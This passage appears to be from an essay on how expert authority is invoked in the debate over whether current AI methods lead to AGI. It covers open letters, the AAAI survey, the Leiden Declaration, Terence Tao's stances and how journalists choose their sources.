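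The extinction statement, published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, was a single sentence, which helped it attract signatures from Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Someone could sign it while believing that the risk was one in a hundred and that AGI was eighty years away. Hinton and Bengio also signed the superintelligence statement, as did the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. This range of supporters shows that the idea has political appeal, but it adds no knowledge of AI beyond what the scientists on the list already had.

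Sceptics also cite lists of signatories. The Next Web wrote that the Leiden Declaration "carries significant weight because of its signatories". It does carry weight on how AI affects mathematics, because the signatories know that subject and the declaration is about it. But according to Gizmodo, Christoph Sorger, secretary general of the International Mathematical Union, which endorsed the declaration, wrote that he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. Such disagreement is normal for an eleven-page document, and it means that nobody can attribute a given sentence to every signatory.

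A list of signatures, such as the one on the employees' statement of July 2026, shows how many people agreed but not how many declined to sign. Even a poor survey is better in this respect. A survey with 475 answers to a direct question is a more useful guide to what share of AI researchers think scaling is enough than a letter about something else with 30,000 signatures.

### "Not an AI person"

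Critics of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, often mention that he did not go to high school or university. But in a 2022 exchange about AI and mathematics, he made a better forecast than Paul Christiano, who has a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Berkeley and had led alignment research at OpenAI. Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at about 8%. AI reached the gold standard in 2025, which gives Yudkowsky a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano 0.85 (lower is better). Both were too doubtful, and one question can't show who is the better forecaster.

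How much Yudkowsky's lack of a degree matters depends on the claim. Much of his case is reasoning about goals and incentives in ordinary language, which readers can check for themselves. Most readers can't check his descriptions of what training does inside a neural network, so for those claims it is reasonable to ask what he has built or published, or whether specialists agree.

Believers in neural networks have also used credentials to dismiss their critics. In 2022 LeCun told the technology site ZDNet that Gary Marcus was "not an AI person" but a psychologist who had never contributed anything to AI. Marcus had been writing about the limits of neural networks since the 1990s. In the same interview LeCun argued that most current approaches to AI would never lead to true intelligence, which largely matched Marcus's own main conclusion. Being a psychologist is also a weak reason to dismiss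 someone in a debate about general intelligence, since psychology is one of the few sciences that has studied it.

Bender's opponents sometimes dismiss her as a linguist, without mentioning that she specialises in computational linguistics. She runs a master's programme in the subject at the University of Washington, and in 2024 she was president of the field's main international association. Her training is relevant to whether a system can learn what words mean from text alone. It is less relevant to how far reinforcement learning can go, but showing that she is wrong about a model's abilities still requires testing the model.

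*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* recommends giving less initial weight to AI researchers from outside deep learning, such as Judea Pearl, who is worried about AI, and Melanie Mitchell, who is not. Its reason is that the methods they worked on have achieved far less than neural networks. Discounting someone from each side is at least fair. But Pearl has a Turing Award too, for work on probability and causes, and many critics think neural networks lack the ability to reason about causes.

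### Boundary-work

Arguments over who counts as a scientist are much older than AI. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn named them "boundary-work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), meaning scientists' efforts to draw a line between science and something else, usually in a way that benefits them.

One of Gieryn's cases is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support for science. Tyndall described science as useful and tested by experiment when his rivals were clergymen, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when they were engineers, who could claim to be more useful still. He chose each description to suit the opponent, though neither was false. Gieryn found that scientists draw such boundaries around science to extend their authority into new territory, to expel rivals, or to keep outsiders from controlling their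 work.

All of these happen in the argument over AGI. LeCun's remark about Marcus was an attempt at expulsion. The computer scientist Joshua Grochow described an attempt at expansion when he told Coda Story that he thinks AI companies are in effect telling the public that they have solved mathematics, the hardest intellectual pursuit, and can therefore solve everything. Mathematicians have responded by defending their field. Several leading ones founded an Association for Human Mathematics in September 2026, and the same week 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's highest prize, declared that the goal of mathematics is human understanding as well as solved problems. If mathematics includes human understanding by definition, no machine can complete it by producing proofs. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* describes both the association and the declaration.

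The medallists may well be right about what mathematics is for. A boundary can be in the right place even if someone benefits from it. Gieryn also described how anatomists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh kept phrenologists out of science. The anatomists had positions to protect, but the phrenologists' claim that they could read character from the shape of the skull was still wrong.

A simple way to test a credential requirement for consistency is to apply it to an ally. Sceptics who ignore Yudkowsky because he has no degree in AI should also ignore the sceptical opinions of novelists and journalists. Believers may be applying the same double standard if they quote Daniel Kokotajlo, who trained in philosophy, but ignore Bender because she is a linguist.

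### How 76% became a dead end

In the AAAI survey of 2024–25, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* soon turned this estimate of likelihood into a definite prediction, reporting that 76% said scaling "will not be sufficient". A respondent who saw a 30% chance of success could have chosen "unlikely" but would not have agreed that scaling will not be sufficient.

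Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* gave the percentage and the wording correctly, but the headline was that most researchers called the industry's spending a "dead end". The question was about AGI, and a data centre can earn back its cost by running chatbots and coding agents that never become AGI. The article's tone had some expert support. Stuart Russell, who helped organise the report, said it had become obvious about a year earlier that the benefits of conventional scaling had levelled off.

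The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, used the figure against companies that say AGI is months or weeks away. It also cited the same report's finding that 84% of respondents thought the neural networks behind large models were insufficient for AGI. These answers are about methods rather than dates, so they count against the companies' claim only if we assume that nobody will find a better method in the next few months. That assumption is reasonable over months, but less so over a decade.

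Many people also shorten the result to "experts think LLMs won't lead to AGI". Replacing "current AI approaches" with "LLMs" does little harm, because someone who doubts that all current approaches together will be enough should also doubt that one of them will. Dropping "scaling up" matters more. A respondent among the 76% could have thought that a bigger language model would fail, but that the same model would succeed if it had a new way of learning from experience. That person would reject the shortened version.

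The survey was still being cited on 12 October 2026, five weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, correctly dates it to March 2025 but reports the researchers' opinion in the present tense. The article's summary also describes them as "pointing to diminishing returns in hardware efficiency", but the article later attributes that argument only to Tim Dettmers. The headline was also out of date, because Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to 2034 in January and his team had since shortened its timelines. The article also places François Chollet at Google, which he has left.

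Believers have misused surveys too. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the New York Times that over 700 top researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had taken part in a survey, and that half of them put the chance of human extinction or something similar from AI at 10% or more. The survey, which AI Impacts ran in 2022, had 738 respondents, but the 10% was the median answer of the 162 who answered one question, and the median for another wording was 5%. The organisers had invited people who published at two academic conferences, regardless of employer.

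The 76% is still good evidence against the claim that experts agreed in early 2025 that scaling would be enough. But Henry Kautz, who chaired one section of the AAAI report, gave a reason for caution in the Gizmodo article. He said that most scientists, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems because perceptions lag "a year or two behind the technology". Rodney Brooks, who chaired another section, complained in the same article that public discussion takes the hype too literally. Either man could support his view with the survey, in which 79% of respondents agreed that the public's view of AI doesn't match reality.

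### The mathematicians' warning

On 2 June 2026, newspapers around the world reported that more than 150 mathematicians had warned governments not to believe the hype about AI. They were covering the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a conference in Leiden the previous September. Its 16 authors, who spent eight months on it, include an anthropologist and a historian, although Gizmodo called them "16 mathematicians".

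One short recommendation to policymakers, headed "Don't believe the hype", is that governments should consult experts, "including mathematicians", and not rely on press releases. The stated reason is that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. That is a good reason to check a company's claim, but the claim may still be correct. A month before this recommendation, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and the disproof was correct despite the company's strong incentive to exaggerate.

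The declaration does not mention AGI. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for errors and credit the people whose work a model draws on. It warns that AI can produce convincing but faulty proofs, and that companies may steer research towards problems that suit their machines. The passage closest to the subject of AGI objects to treating particular mathematical tasks as measures of a product's general reasoning. Another notes that companies often assume that skill at proving theorems will extend to reasoning in general, but does not argue that this assumption is false.

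Tangermann, in *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to "Believe the Hype" About AI*, presented the mathematicians' declaration as perhaps the strongest public rebuke yet to claims about AI's mathematical ability, "throwing cold water" on the idea of a revolution in the field. But the declaration's opening paragraph says recent AI "may already have initiated a significant chapter" in the history of mathematics. Mind Matters, a site sceptical of AI, went further than Tangermann and set the declaration against people it described as trapped in the "nonsense" that AI is becoming human, which the declaration never discusses.

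Other outlets were more careful. Leiden University (2026) collected the headlines, which range from the New York Times reporting that mathematicians urged caution to *Nature* suggesting that other fields should develop similar rules. Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, quoted Ilka Agricola, chair of the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, as saying that AI used responsibly "can be extremely useful and helpful". But Agricola thought the mess around it was beginning to outweigh the benefit.

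The number of signatures on the Leiden Declaration grew well beyond 150, passing 2,100 by 11 June, and the declaration's *Signatories* page later listed 4,487. Not all the signatories are mathematicians, and the list includes students, a professor of theoretical physics and a computational scientist.

In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, wrote to its president to express their "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI". *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day. Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, explained the letter's purpose in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026). He wrote that people often ask whether the alarm is just hype from AI companies, and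 that mathematicians "can see independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is worrying.

Within four months, then, two documents had drawn on the authority of mathematicians, one to tell governments not to believe the hype and the other to tell the public that the danger is more than hype. A person could consistently sign both, because companies can exaggerate their products while the technology improves at an alarming rate, and because the Navier–Stokes proof had appeared between the two documents.

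Mathematicians are very well qualified to judge AI's work in mathematics, because they can tell whether a proof is correct, how hard the problem was and whether the ideas were new. The signatories of the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* also declared that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. Tim Gowers of Cambridge, who helped to check one of OpenAI's proofs, kept to his own field when he wrote, according to Coda Story, that even if AI stopped improving, people would probably find it very difficult to compete at solving mathematical problems. Whether the same systems will learn to run a company, or endanger civilisation, depends on much that mathematicians haven't studied, so their views support such conclusions only as far as progress in mathematics predicts progress elsewhere.

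### Both sides of Terence Tao

Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, is probably the best-known living mathematician, and people on all sides of this dispute have wanted his support. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026) announced in its headline that he thought AI "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. The article itself was more modest. Tao's reason was that AI now "saves more time than it wastes", and he found current models to be useful assistants but not peers. In late May OpenAI released a video in which he praised what its products could do for research.

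Days later Tao endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* "wholeheartedly", although it criticizes companies for using mathematics to advertise their products. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write the declaration, told the news agency AFP that it was "not healthy" to keep turning to Tao as if he were the voice of mathematics, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). On 11 June, in Columbia University's *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris himself cited Tao's endorsement as a sign of the declaration's success.

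Tao was also among the 25 Fields medallists who signed the September statement. Howlett reports that by then he was writing with mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement", and thought companies had become more interested in racing to build powerful AI than in its value to society. He also supported the letter to the Royal Society, but wasn't eligible to sign because he had worked with the AI industry. That rule protected the letter from suspicion of industry influence, but it also excluded people who know the models especially well.

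Tao can consistently think that the tools are useful and improving and that the companies are behaving badly. He is an excellent source on the tools' usefulness and progress because he reports his own experience in his own field and has changed his mind as the models changed. In 2024 he had compared working with a model to advising a mediocre graduate student. But neither his remarks about AI research assistants nor his complaints about the industry settle whether such assistants will become AGI.

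One researcher told Coda Story that "the social pressure to agree with Terry Tao is really strong". If mathematicians share his view because of that pressure, even a hundred of them may add little evidence for it. Tao apparently sees the problem. When Coda Story asked for an interview, his university referred the reporters to a document on his website. Anthropic's Claude maintains the document from his public writings and talks, and it states that his influence on the discussion should diminish. That may be an accurate account of his opinion, but anyone who quotes it is quoting a language model's summary of his views.

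### Whom journalists quote

Most people encounter experts through the news, so reporters' choice of sources matters. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford University studied 760 articles about AI from six British outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Elon Musk, who had never done AI research, appeared in 12% of the articles.

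That study is eight years old and covers AI in general. No one appears to have counted whom journalists quote on whether current methods lead to AGI. A preference for company sources would probably favour believers, since companies announce products and sceptics mostly react to them. But an "AI godfather" contradicting an AI company makes a good headline, and few sceptics are famous, so readers may see the same handful of names repeatedly.

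Journalists often try to be fair by quoting one person from each side, which misleads readers when nearly all experts are on one side. For *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers. They found that 53% gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although climate scientists had largely agreed that people were responsible. In experiments published in 2016, Derek Koehler told people how many experts on a panel took each side of various economic questions. Even with these numbers, people who also read a comment from each side were worse at telling the questions on which the experts agreed from those on which they were divided.

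A fifty-fifty debate might create this kind of false balance on whether AI could ever match people, or whether today's models make mistakes. But there is no consensus on whether current methods are enough for AGI. Even the 76% majority in the AAAI survey left a substantial minority. The more likely error is to present agreement that doesn't exist. Voss's article carries the description "Experts agree LLMs lack key reasoning", but the experts in it are Chollet, Marcus, Mitchell and Dettmers, all of whom are known for doubting the present approach. On the other side, the New York Times gave a March 2025 interview with a former White House adviser on AI the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", though the government could only have had a forecast.

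A reporter can create the same impression without any bias. If 76% of researchers doubt that scaling is enough and a reporter calls three of them at random, the chance that all three are doubters is 0.76³, or about 44%. Readers of an article quoting only those three would have no way to know that about a quarter of the field did not share their view.
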